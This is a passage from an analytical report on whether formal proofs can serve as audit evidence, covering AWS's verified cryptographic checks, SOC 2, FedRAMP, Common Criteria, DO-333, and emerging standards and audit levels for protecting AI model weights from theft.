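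The second preference is harder to defend than the first. If a program has 200 calls that create keys or choose a cipher, and one of them is wrong, an auditor who reads 25 at random has a 12.5 percent chance of seeing it. A tool that finds 88 percent of such mistakes would be far more likely to catch it.

Auditors can calculate the risk in relying on a random sample, but nobody knows how often a bug-finding tool will miss mistakes in a particular company's code. A tool that cannot recognize a certain mistake will also overlook every instance of it, year after year. These are good reasons not to let an unsound tool replace the auditor's own review, but auditors can still use one to help choose what to read.

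The benchmark deserves some caution. The researchers corrected the labels themselves, though for sensible reasons. For example, they reclassified 19 unsafe calls in code that never ran, since an auditor would object to those too. They also used only the 11 of 16 categories of mistake that their own tools covered. The comparison left out key length, the one control for which the auditors had accepted the checker, because none of the rival tools checked it.

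### Trusting the checker like a compiler

The auditors have some reason to think the checker deserves the same trust as a compiler. Both are general tools that run the same way on everyone's code, and anyone can examine the checker or test it on a program with a known fault.

Years of trouble-free use are weaker evidence for a checker than for a compiler, because a checker's mistakes are harder to notice. A compiler bug makes programs crash or give wrong answers, and someone complains. When a checker wrongly passes a program, it gives no warnings, which is the result its users wanted, so they have no reason to complain.

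The checker's code, which Kellogg and colleagues describe as very short, also relies on the Checker Framework, a larger open-source project that contains most of the implementation.

Gaps in coverage are probably a bigger risk than bugs. The key-length checker had rules for four key-generating libraries. If a team used a fifth, even a bug-free checker would report nothing, because it would have no rule to apply. The checker also doesn't cover code written in languages other than Java.

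On balance, trusting the checker was defensible for this control, provided that the auditors read the rules for each library, found out which libraries the services use to create keys, and confirmed that the code the checker passed is the code that AWS runs. They could also have planted a 128-bit key in a test copy to see whether the release stops, which would take a few minutes. Kellogg and colleagues do not say whether the auditors did any of this.

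This case supports only limited generalization. The researchers argue that any control auditors now check by reading source code could be automated, because auditors design such controls for people who do not know the program. The rules are simple, and a reader can usually test them by reading one small part of the code. That argument is plausible, and the researchers had already built prototypes for two more rules, one on encrypting stored data and one on protecting data with checksums.

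The AWS auditors' acceptance of a type checker is little guide to whether they would accept the proofs about the Nitro Isolation Engine. An auditor can quickly read twelve rules about key lengths and see that they match the control, but judging the engine's Isabelle specifications takes a specialist.

### Who accepted the evidence

Two of the four researchers worked at AWS, a third was affiliated with both AWS and the University of Washington, and the fourth did some of the work as an AWS intern. They do not name the auditors or say which certificates the evidence supported, and their account is the only source for the auditors' views.

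The auditors may have been from Coalfire, a security firm that assesses AWS. Kellogg and colleagues write that the auditors had spoken publicly about the benefits of verification, and cite a session that AWS and Coalfire shared at an AWS security conference in June 2019. They list three speakers, including Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew. All Things Distributed advertised the session as covering "higher-assurance models for auditors and customers". AWS and Coalfire had been promoting proofs as audit evidence since 2018, when they gave a talk proposing that auditors use output from Zelkova and Tiros.

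So Coalfire was probably one of the unnamed auditors. If so, the evidence may have supported payment-card or FedRAMP assessments, which Coalfire mentions in describing its work on AWS, rather than SOC 2, for which AWS uses Ernst & Young.

Coalfire had reasons to welcome the new method. Kellogg and colleagues note that the auditors' costs fell and that they could advertise higher assurance than their competitors. Coalfire also announced a commercial partnership with AWS in 2023, which McAndrew said would speed up sales opportunities for their "mutual customers". These interests don't mean that the auditors were wrong to accept the checker, but an endorsement from a party with less to gain would be stronger evidence.

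AWS's public descriptions in 2019 also went beyond the practice the study later documented. At the June conference, Byron Cook, who led AWS's automated reasoning group, discussed a control requiring all stored data to be encrypted. In SiliconANGLE's *AWS leverages automated reasoning as its ‘secret weapon’ to enhance cloud security* (2019), Cook described a tool that constructs a proof and saves it in a file. AWS gives the file to an auditor, who replays the proof with a simple open-source program.

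Kellogg and colleagues do not describe such a file, and their checker for encrypted storage was still a prototype in 2020. In the same month as Cook's interview, All Things Distributed listed automated compliance verification among AWS's future plans. Cook may have been describing a separate project or a goal.

An auditor given a replayable proof has to trust only the small program that replays it, not the complicated software that found it. The type checker requires the auditor to trust the whole analysis, and to have the company's source code to run it again.

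### A review without a proof

In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group to review the design of the Nitro System. Redford (2023) announced the results in *Public Report* in May. The review is a useful comparison because it used conventional evidence to address sweeping claims about access to customer data.

AWS made seven claims, most of which concern its own staff. They include:

- No employee of the cloud provider can log in to the underlying server.
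- No administrative interface can reach customer content on that server.
- AWS always logs access to those interfaces.
- Servers run only software that AWS has tested and signed.

Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition of the full report, concluded that the design fully supported all seven security claims. They relied mostly on interviews with senior Nitro engineers and on design documents from AWS. They did not test the system or examine its implementation in detail, and they said they could not guarantee that the implementation matched the design. The review did not cover the hypervisor or the Nitro cards' software.

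The review supports the claim that AWS employees cannot access a customer's data, but it did not examine the program that kept one customer's virtual machine from reading another's. A customer worried about attacks from another customer on the same server would learn very little from it.

AWS's own summary, Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, was less careful. Liguori listed the seven claims and wrote that NCC Group's report "validates" them. Liguori also quoted the reviewers' qualification that they had found no gaps "as a matter of design" and referred readers to the full report for its scope and methods, but the summary did not mention that the reviewers had done no technical testing.

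Each of the seven claims is a "no", "always" or "only" statement, so a single exception would make it false. Interviews are weak evidence for such claims because the engineers may not know about an exception. Similarly, the teams behind the four AWS services had overlooked some of their own code.

Yet in the design review, Redford and Kuan considered questions that the type checker could not address, such as who could approve software changes, how quickly access credentials expired, and whether staff had any legitimate reason to see customer data. A proof could answer some technical questions, such as whether any administrative command returns the contents of a guest's memory, but it could not show that AWS had told the reviewers about every such command.

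### Since 2020

It is unclear how widely auditors have accepted machine-checked evidence since the study. AWS open-sourced its checkers and encouraged customers and other companies to use them, but a company that did so would have little reason to announce it. The detailed tests behind an audit opinion seldom become public. AWS's SOC 2 report is confidential, and cloud providers generally share their FedRAMP evidence with government customers instead of publishing it. Outsiders would therefore have trouble telling how many controls, if any, AWS's auditors rely on proofs to check.

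Recent changes have made audit evidence easier for software to process but have not turned it into formal proof. In *Spring 2026 SOC 1 and 2 reports are now available in OSCAL* (2026), AWS announced versions of the reports in a standard machine-readable format. A customer's software can now extract a control and its test result, but the result may still come from an auditor's manual review of 25 screenshots.

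"Automated" can be misleading in the same way, because an automated control doesn't necessarily involve a proof. In AWS Audit Manager, a service that gathers evidence for customers' own audits, the term means only that the service collects the evidence itself. Its SOC 2 template has 15 automated controls and 46 manual ones, according to AWS's *SSAE-18 SOC 2*. Some of the automatically collected evidence may come from AWS Config, whose rules on public storage folders use Zelkova. In that case, a customer's auditor may already be relying on a solver's proof, but sees only that the folder passed.

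## Do audit and certification rules have a place for proofs?

Neither SOC 2 nor FedRAMP's standard sets of controls require or forbid formal proofs. An auditor who accepts a proof under these schemes has to fit it into rules written mainly for documents, interviews and samples. The Common Criteria, for security products, and DO-333, for aircraft software, already set conditions for proofs.

### SOC 2

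A SOC 2 examination follows AICPA's attestation standards. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*, section 105 of those standards applies to every engagement, and section 205 adds rules for examinations that start from management's assertion. Neither section mentions formal proofs. Section 205 requires evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate. O'Reilly's *Appendix B Definitions of Terms* defines appropriateness as the relevance and reliability of the evidence in supporting the auditor's opinion.

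A proof covers every case in its model, so it easily provides enough evidence about that model. Showing that the proof is relevant to the control being audited is harder. For example, a proof that every encryption key has 256 bits does not help an auditor assess a control on who may use the keys.

Section 205 also requires the auditor to evaluate whether information from the audited company is reliable enough to use. This includes the proof, since the company usually produces it. Where necessary, the auditor must obtain evidence that the information is accurate and complete, and judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough.

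Suppose a company claims that no outsider can read the storage buckets holding its customers' data, and gives the auditor a solver's report showing that all 400 buckets passed. The auditor should first read the specification the solver checked them against. If it used Amazon's definition of "public", a bucket open to 16 million IP addresses could pass. The report would then be accurate but wouldn't support the company's claim.

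The auditor then needs to know whether 400 is the right number. If the company's billing records show 412 buckets, someone has to explain the other 12. A company can easily miss part of its own systems, as the AWS teams did when they overlooked some of their key-generating code.

To test accuracy, the auditor could open a dummy bucket to the public and see whether the tool flags it. The auditor could also rerun the tool on a few real policies and compare the results with the report. The auditor should find out how the report treats policies on which the solver gave no answer, because a tool that counted those as passes would make the whole report unreliable. For a Type 2 opinion, the auditor would also need evidence that the check ran at every change.

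An ordinary IT auditor could do nearly all of this, because most of the work concerns what goes into the solver and what people do with the answer, rather than the logic in between.

AICPA's *Effect of the use of software tools on SOC 2® examinations* (2026) addresses a similar case, the dashboards that many companies now use to collect audit evidence. According to a summary of the 2021 version by Linford & Co, an audit firm, an auditor cannot rely on the tool alone and has to inspect other evidence, question staff, watch them carry out controls, and validate a sample of the tool's results. A cautious auditor would treat a solver's report the same way, although the guidance was not written with solvers in mind.

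Sampling has a narrower purpose here than in an ordinary audit. The auditor can check 25 of the 400 passes to learn whether the tool read the live policy and recorded the solver's answer correctly. The sample adds very little evidence for the solver's conclusion about any one policy, because the auditor can try only a handful of requests.

AICPA has become more worried about tools in general. Dozens of vendors now sell them, and some promise results in weeks or even hours, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. AICPA has told peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work, to look for firms that rely too heavily on tools. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* lists warning signs such as identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures for different clients.

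This could cause trouble for an auditor who used the same sound checker for every client, because each test would look alike. The auditor would need to record in the file what differed, such as the libraries each client used to create keys and the assumptions each result depended on.

### Using a specialist

Few accountants could judge whether an Isabelle theorem about a hypervisor describes the isolation that customers expect. Section 205 allows an auditor to use a specialist, but the auditor remains responsible for the opinion and must evaluate the specialist's competence and objectivity. The auditor must also obtain a "sufficient understanding of the field of expertise", as quoted in Unified Compliance's *Engage subject matter experts when the auditor requires additional expertise*. Without that understanding, the auditor could not set the specialist's task or tell whether the work was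 adequate. AICPA's SOC 2 guide gives the example of an IT specialist who knows an unusual or proprietary operating system, which is fairly close to the expertise a hypervisor proof would need.

Auditors may find it harder to hire an objective specialist than a competent one, because formal verification is a small field and AWS employs many of its best-known researchers. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026) reports that AICPA's ethics rules will have a new definition of an audit's "engagement team" that explicitly excludes outside specialists, for engagements that begin on or after December 15, 2026. The definition affects how firms apply the independence rules, so the auditor's own inquiries into a specialist's ties to the audited company will matter a great deal.

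In February 2026, AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed a revision of section 205 that would make the treatment of proofs a little clearer. According to Journal of Accountancy, the revision would add requirements for using the work of "management's specialist", an expert who helps the company prepare the information under audit. AWS's proof engineers would probably fit that description. An auditor who relied on their work would then have to follow the rules for such experts instead of treating the proof like any other company document.

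GAO, the US government's audit office, agreed with the definition of management's specialist and the proposed approach to evidence in examinations (GAO, 2026). The board received 23 responses, according to AICPA's *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026). The board was still discussing them in August, Bright Defense reports. If adopted, the revision will apply to engagements that begin on or after June 15, 2029.

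### FedRAMP's unused controls

FedRAMP's older route uses SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and SP 800-53A, NIST's guide to assessing those controls. Their treatment of proofs also matters outside government purchasing because *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI developers, is an addition to SP 800-53.

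SP 800-53A gives assessors three methods:

- **Examine:** read, inspect or analyze documents, mechanisms or activities.
- **Interview:** discuss the control with the people responsible for it.
- **Test:** run a mechanism under set conditions and compare what it does with what it should do.

A solver's result belongs under "examine", because the solver analyzes a policy without sending any requests to the live system. Recording it as a test would mislead readers into thinking someone had tried the real system. Testing is still useful alongside a proof. For example, the assessor could submit a bad policy and confirm that the release process rejects it.

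The guide also grades coverage as basic, focused or comprehensive. Even comprehensive coverage means only a sufficiently large sample. A proof about every possible request to a bucket covers far more than a sample, but the guide has no grade above comprehensive.

Some controls in SP 800-53 require proofs. They resemble the requirements of the "Orange Book", the US Defense Department's computer security criteria from the 1980s, whose highest class was for systems with a formally verified design.

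Control SA-17(1), "formal policy model", requires the developer to write a mathematical model of a security policy and prove that the model is consistent and would enforce the policy if implemented. AWS's confidentiality and integrity theorems for the Nitro Isolation Engine are roughly this kind of result.

Control SA-17(3), "formal correspondence", connects the policy model to the product. The developer writes a formal specification of the interfaces to all security-relevant hardware and software, including their effects and error messages. For a hypervisor, these would include its hypercalls. The developer then has to show that:

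- the specification is consistent with the policy model, by proof as far as feasible and informal argument for the rest;
- the specification covers all the security-relevant interfaces;
- the specification accurately describes what the developer built.

SA-17(3) is easier to meet than its title suggests because it requires proof only "as far as feasible". AWS has not yet formally verified the engine's handling of PCI devices, but it could cover that gap with an informal argument if the specification included the device operations. The control also doesn't require a proof about source code, though AWS has one for the operations it has verified.

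AC-25 covers the reference monitor, the component that decides whether to allow each access. The monitor must be tamperproof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. AC-25 does not require a proof, but a program that meets these requirements would be a good candidate for one. AWS moved isolation into a small engine for much the same reason.

FedRAMP's low, moderate and high baselines list the controls that a provider must meet at each level. None of them includes the three controls above.

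| Control | What the developer must do | FedRAMP baselines |
|---|---|---|
| SA-11(1), static code analysis | Run analysis tools on the code and document the results | Moderate and high |
| SA-17, architecture and design | Document the security design | High |
| SA-17(1), formal policy model | Prove that the policy model is consistent and sufficient | None |
| SA-17(3), formal correspondence | Relate the model to the product, partly by proof | None |
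| AC-25, reference monitor | Build an access checker small enough to analyze fully | None |

A government agency could still write SA-17(1) into a contract. But a buyer who sees only that a service meets the high baseline has no reason to think anyone has proved anything about it.

SA-11(1) is the closest the baselines come to machine-checked evidence. The sound type checker from the AWS audits would satisfy it. But the control does not require sound analysis, so the desktop version of SpotBugs could satisfy it too, even though it found none of the cryptographic mistakes in Kellogg and colleagues' benchmark.

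PCI DSS, the payment card standard, gives companies more freedom to propose their own evidence. Under its "customized approach", a company can meet the objective of many requirements with a control it designed itself. The company has to document the control and analyze the risks, and the assessor then devises tests for it. A company could offer a proof this way, though the standard does not mention proofs and an assessor might not know how to test one.

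### FedRAMP 20x and the passing score

FedRAMP's new 20x route had moved beyond pilots to full certifications by late 2026. It relies on Key Security Indicators, which are short descriptions of security outcomes such as "restricting network traffic" or "ensuring least privilege". The indicators largely let providers choose their techniques, so a provider can use a formal proof to support an indicator but doesn't need one to meet it.

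AWS's *Building machine-readable FedRAMP 20x evidence on AWS* describes how a provider could produce the evidence. Software collects results from AWS's monitoring services, matches each result to an indicator, and calculates the percentage of checks that passed. It then uses the same data to generate one report for people and another for software, because FedRAMP requires the two to agree. Under the 2026 rules, providers must check their machine-based resources at least every three days for a Class C certification and every seven days for Class B. Evidence from these checks is much more recent than the 14-month-old evidence in some SOC reports.

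Some of these results already come from proofs by tools such as IAM Access Analyzer, which uses Zelkova, and the network reachability analysis in Amazon Inspector, which uses Tiros. Other checks just look up a setting, such as whether a service replaces its encryption keys regularly. AWS's sample report lists the rules behind a result but not the method each rule uses, so an assessor could not tell from the report alone which passing results a solver had proved.

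The sample reports that 142 out of 142 resources comply with an indicator, a score of 100 percent. Imagine that the resources are storage buckets and the company wants to claim that no outsider can read any of them. Stated as a formula, the claim is:

For every bucket *b* and every outside request *r*: not Allowed*_b_*(*r*)

A solver can prove that the claim holds for every request to a given bucket, but showing that it holds for every bucket depends on counting the buckets that pass. A forgotten bucket would be left out of both the number passed and the total, so a score of 142 out of 142 supports the whole claim only if the company has no other buckets.

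If one bucket fails, the claim is false, and a thief may need only that bucket, but the score is still 141 out of 142, or 99.3 percent. Combining more checks makes the failure even harder to see. AWS supplies sets of 128 rules for this purpose. If all 128 applied to each of 142 resources, there would be 18,176 results, and a single open bucket would leave the overall score above 99.99 percent.

The time between checks creates another gap. If someone opens a bucket for 12 hours and the check runs every 72 hours, there is a one in six chance that a check falls within those 12 hours. AWS Config also keeps a history of configuration changes, so an assessor who searched it could find any openings the checks missed. Better still, the company could run the solver before each change takes effect, as AWS's teams did with the type checker, so that the bucket never opens.

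A perfect score can also come from checks that measure the wrong thing. The sample is only an illustration, but its indicator, "validating resource integrity", concerns whether anyone has tampered with the system. Two of the indicator's three sources check whether disks are encrypted and whether encryption keys rotate. Disk encryption mainly stops a thief from reading data, and neither check would normally reveal an altered file. The third source, a scan of the code that sets up the infrastructure, may test integrity more directly. A proof with the wrong specification would mislead in the same way as checks that measure the wrong thing.

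An assessor who wants to know whether any outsider can reach the data should therefore ask for the inventory and the list of failures, and give the percentage very little weight.

### What FIPS 140-3 tests

FedRAMP also relies on FIPS 140-3, a separate US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and handles keys. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and a joint American and Canadian program issues the certificates. The standard has four levels, and Thiergart and colleagues would require at least Level 3 for the devices that encrypt network links between an AI developer's sites.

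The scheme first tests the algorithms by giving the module inputs and comparing its outputs with known correct answers. The laboratory then reviews the documentation and source code, tries the module's services and self-tests, and checks how the module stores and erases keys. At the higher levels, the laboratory also tests physical protection against tampering.

Known-answer tests cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. With a single key, the AES cipher can encrypt 2^128 different blocks, about 3.4 × 10^38. These tests expose gross errors almost immediately, but some bugs affect very few inputs. Public-key cryptography uses arithmetic on very large numbers, and a mistake in carrying a digit may matter so rarely that random tests would almost never find it, whereas a proof that the arithmetic is correct would rule it out.

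The standard comes close to formal methods at Level 4. The developer must annotate each part of the code with the conditions that should hold before and after it runs, much like the contracts AWS wrote for its isolation engine. But the developer doesn't have to prove that the code satisfies them.

AWS's cryptographic library, AWS-LC, has both a FIPS 140-3 validation and machine-checked proofs of some of its routines. The library still had to pass the usual tests, which is reasonable because a proof about arithmetic doesn't show whether the module erases old keys. Those tests apply with or without proofs, so a FIPS certificate is not evidence that the developer has proved any of the code.

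### Common Criteria

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, operating systems and network devices. The developer writes a "security target", which defines the product and its security claims. A licensed laboratory evaluates the claims, and a national authority issues the certificate.

The standard defines seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means a more demanding evaluation, but not necessarily a broader claim. A data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, has reached EAL7. Such a thorough evaluation was practical largely because the device's claim is very narrow.

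Proofs become compulsory at EAL6. The developer must provide a formal model of the security policy, define what counts as a secure state, and prove that the product cannot reach an insecure one. The developer must also show that the model corresponds to the functional specification, which describes what the product does at its interfaces.

EAL7 extends the formal work to the design. The developer writes both the functional specification and the high-level design in formal notation, alongside less formal versions, and proves that the specification and design correspond. The evaluators also examine the source code, test the product independently, and try to break into it as a highly capable attacker would.

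Even EAL7 doesn't require a proof about the source code. The developer has to map the design to the code, and the evaluators check the mapping by review and testing. The proofs for the seL4 kernel and the verified parts of AWS's isolation engine go further by covering the code itself. But a proof alone would not earn a certificate. The developer would also have to provide evidence about matters such as secure delivery and user instructions, and the product would have to withstand the evaluators' attacks.

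The closest precedent for AWS's engine is INTEGRITY-178B, a separation kernel from Green Hills Software for military and aviation systems. It received a certificate at EAL6 with some additional requirements in 2008, so certifying a small isolating program with the help of formal methods is not new.

Such certificates have remained rare. Under the main international agreement, countries recognize one another's certificates only up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 for products that follow a jointly agreed profile. Other arrangements, mostly European, go higher for certain kinds of product. A certificate also applies only to a specific version in a specific configuration. This suits a smart card much better than cloud software that may change every week, though a developer can limit the certificate to a small component that rarely changes.

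In a Common Criteria evaluation, the developer writes the model and the proof, and an independent laboratory decides whether they match the product. This division of labor is probably the most useful part of the evaluation for an auditor, since neither SOC 2 nor FedRAMP assigns anyone the laboratory's role.

### DO-333

Aviation has the most detailed rules for replacing other evidence with proofs. Aircraft makers usually follow DO-178C, a standard that grades software by how serious a failure would be. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. DO-333, a supplement published in 2011, explains how developers can use formal methods to meet some of DO-178C's objectives, including ones they normally meet by testing.

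Airbus had replaced some tests of individual software components with proofs on the A380 before the supplement existed. Developers don't have to use proofs, but those who do must satisfy several conditions.

The method must be sound, and the developer must justify that it is. This requirement would rule out all four bug-finding tools in Kellogg and colleagues' comparison as substitutes for testing.

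The developer must also describe and justify every assumption, and reviewers must check that the formal version of each requirement means the same as the original. For the isolation engine, AWS would have to explain why it is safe to rely on the Rust compiler and the processor, instead of just stating those assumptions.

Aircraft run compiled programs, but most proofs concern source code. A developer who wants a source-code proof to replace tests of the compiled program must therefore show that compilation preserves the property they proved. They might do this by comparing the compiler's output with the source, or by using a compiler that has itself been proved correct. Some tests on the real hardware are still required, because a model of the processor may be wrong.

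Developers who replace tests with proofs also lose a way to find unintended code. Engineers normally measure which parts of the code their tests have run, and this can reveal code that serves no requirement. A proof that the software meets every requirement might not reveal an extra function. DO-333 therefore requires developers to show by other means that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended code. A proof about an access-control program might also miss a forgotten administrative command.

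Finally, the developer may have to qualify the proof tool, which means showing that it does what its users rely on it to do in the setting where they use it. The companion standard DO-330 sets five levels of rigor. A tool that can only miss errors needs less scrutiny than one that can introduce them, but it needs more if the developer uses its results to justify skipping other checks on important software. The same principle makes sense for audits, where a solver that replaces the auditor's review needs much more scrutiny than one that helps the auditor choose which folders to open.

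As far as the published account shows, the AWS auditors applied a much looser standard, trusting the type checker as they would a compiler. But a mistake there would have left a service with a weak key, not caused an aircraft to crash.

A SOC 2 auditor could adopt most of DO-333's conditions under AICPA's current attestation standards, which leave the choice of procedures to the auditor's judgment. Before letting a proof replace manual review, the auditor could require the company to justify the proof's assumptions, show that the code in the proof is the code in use, and test the proof tool on known faults. Companies would have more reason to prepare that evidence if AICPA or FedRAMP published the conditions, because they can't know in advance what a particular auditor will accept.

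## What do audits of AI developers' weight security examine?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. For weight security, the closest candidates are a 2024 report that grades defenses by the attacker they should stop, and a 2026 draft standard for the highest of those grades. Most security audits that AI developers undergo today cover the services they sell, and may hardly examine how the weights are protected.

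### RAND's five security levels

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), an American research organization, interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. The report identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing an employee or breaking in with weapons. It then defines five security levels by the attackers that a system should be able to stop:

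- SL1: amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack indiscriminately
- SL2: professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target
- SL3: criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees
- SL4: standard operations by the leading state hacking organizations
- SL5: top-priority operations by the most capable of those organizations

To assign defenses to levels, RAND asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. A defense against an attack generally went into the lowest level whose attacker was rated above 1.

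At SL2, for example, a developer keeps weights only on servers and never on local devices. Some developers may not have met this requirement. Lisa Thiergart, the SL5 draft standard's first author, said in an undated talk, *Security*, that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3, staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, sensitive access needs more than one person's approval, and an elite outside team tries to break in.

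Each level combines an outcome, such as stopping a criminal syndicate, with a list of measures that experts think would achieve it. An auditor can check the measures but cannot directly observe the outcome. Hiring people to attack the system can show that the defenses are too weak, but if those attackers fail, a real intelligence agency might still succeed, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation, but the risk of theft also depends on the number of attempts. If ten independent groups each had a 10 percent chance of stealing the weights, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 65 percent. A developer could therefore be likely to lose its weights even if its defenses would stop most attempts.

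RAND says the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Many items would need to be more precise before anyone could audit against them. For instance, the lists call for "substantial funding" for the outside attack team but don't specify an amount. An auditor could use the lists as a starting point, but readers can learn very little about what the auditor tested from a claim of "SL3" alone.

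The research ideas that make models better are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to these ideas and defines a separate set of five levels for them. A thief can learn an idea in a short conversation, so a developer could pass a strict audit of its weights and still lose much of what a competitor wants.

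### Weight Enclaves

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies, wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The first version mainly covers what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It is an "overlay" on NIST's SP 800-53, meaning it selects controls from that catalog and adds AI-specific instructions.

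A developer following the draft would have an SL5 Network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system. Inside it are Weight Enclaves, isolated areas for machines that need direct access to the most sensitive models, for example to train them, run them or study their internal workings. Each enclave occupies a single site, and enclaves at different sites may not connect directly to each other.

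Four kinds of protection surround the weights:

- Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that copying the weights would take impractically long even if nobody noticed the theft.
- Only code that has passed testing and carries a valid digital signature can run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside.
- The accelerators block the computers that host them from reading sensitive memory, and encrypt the data they send each other.
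- Staff are vetted at one of five levels. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure areas unescorted, and two of them must always be present.

The limit on outbound data works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must leave the enclave. The draft acknowledges this and does not yet set a figure for the limit.

Much of this would be fairly easy to audit by ordinary means. An auditor could try to send data out faster than the limit allows, try to load an unsigned program onto an accelerator, and compare the door records with the list of vetted staff. The draft requires developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the chips keep the host out of protected memory and reject unsigned code. It also includes a NIST control that requires testing whether information can be smuggled out.

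Some of the hardware may not be available in time. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on a protected area of the host's processor for memory isolation, whereas under the draft the accelerator should control that isolation. Chip makers' security claims also excluded physical attacks. Because such features take years to design, the draft calls for developers to negotiate with chip makers early. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level.

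### Where the draft stops short of proof

The draft includes the control SA-17, which covers documenting a system's security design, but none of its formal enhancements. The draft's own guidance on SA-17 concerns supply chains and the choice of components. It also reproduces a NIST note that mentions formal policy models, but only as a subject covered by other standards, including the Common Criteria. A developer could therefore comply with the draft without producing a formal proof.

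This gap is surprising in a standard meant to stop the world's most capable attackers. The draft is incomplete, and the Task Force plans to add most of the controls from existing high-security baselines. But one of those baselines, FedRAMP High, also lacks the formal enhancements, so the Task Force would probably have to add them separately.

The draft comes closest to requiring a proof in its rules for code on accelerators. A digital signature shows that someone approved a piece of code, but several approved pieces may be dangerous in combination. Suppose one operation copies weights into temporary memory for a calculation, and another sends the contents of temporary memory out as the model's answer. Both are harmless in normal use, but an attacker who controlled the host computer could run them one after the other and send out the weights.

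Thiergart and colleagues suggest two ways to prevent this. The accelerator's built-in software could check that operations run only in an approved order. Or the developer could use "fused kernels", programs that combine several operations into one so that the host cannot rearrange them. The draft describes these kernels as "verified to not exfiltrate data individually or through composition".

The draft doesn't define "verified", which could mean that someone has read the code, tested it or proved the property. A proof would suit this well because a test can try only some of the possible combinations. The draft leaves open whether either method is practical for training and running large models.

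The draft borrows its construction rules from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on rooms for highly secret material. But it would have a developer's own chief security officer or site manager certify that a facility complies. The draft also leaves open whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

A company's own assertion, without an independent opinion on it, probably gives outsiders very little assurance. An outside inspector could check the walls, alarms and doors against the published rules, so verifying physical security is fairly simple if developers are willing to let inspectors in.

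The Task Force's overlay may also have a government counterpart. NIST is developing its own voluntary SP 800-53 overlays for AI systems and asked for comments on an outline for predictive AI by February 2026.

### How sure can the auditor be?

RAND's levels describe how strong the defenses should be. Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale, AI Assurance Levels, for how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The two scales are independent, so an auditor with excellent access could be almost certain that a developer's weights are poorly protected, while another could conclude only tentatively that a developer had reached SL3.

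The proposed audits would cover four risks: information security (including theft of weights), deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, and social harms such as emotional dependence. The table lists the evidence most relevant to weight security.

| Level | Length | Main evidence | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Company statements, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
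| AAL-2 | Months | Security documents, decision records, past incidents, interviews across several teams | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Authority to examine any system, full access to models, continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself or with the hardware supply chain |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams | Evasion methods and cryptographic flaws that nobody yet knows about |

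An AAL-1 audit would reveal little about weight security, because the auditor mainly queries one AI system and reads selected documents about it. Neither shows how many copies of the weights exist. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mostly on direct evidence and could find basic failures of security controls. The auditor directly verifies every important part of the developer's security procedures only at AAL-3.

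Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

The higher levels are hard to reach partly because an auditor has to show that nothing important is missing. Examining the public service would not reveal that someone had carried weights out of a data center on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues suggest rewards for whistleblowers, along with technical records that account for how the company used its computing power. These methods could help reveal a hidden copy but can't directly show that none exists.

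Formal verification appears explicitly at AAL-4, where the auditor would use "formally verified open-source cryptographic provenance tooling". Such software keeps tamper-evident records of where models and data came from, and comes with a proof that it works as specified. Brundage and colleagues also suggest verifying one-way devices that would report a few agreed facts from a data center without letting anyone send commands back in. They also discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement about private data is true without revealing the data.

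Nearly all of these uses concern the auditor's tools. Brundage and colleagues do not propose that developers prove properties of their own defenses, such as the access rules for the servers that hold the weights. Proofs about audit tools are valuable because both sides have to trust the tools and each may suspect the other of tampering. However, an authorized reader could still steal the weights even if the tools perfectly recorded who read them.

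### What auditors examine today

AI developers already undergo many conventional security audits. Anthropic and OpenAI both have SOC 2 reports and certificates under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Both have also sought FedRAMP authorization for products. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of auditing mature, but say that assessment of AI-specific risks, including protections for model weights, is "far less developed".

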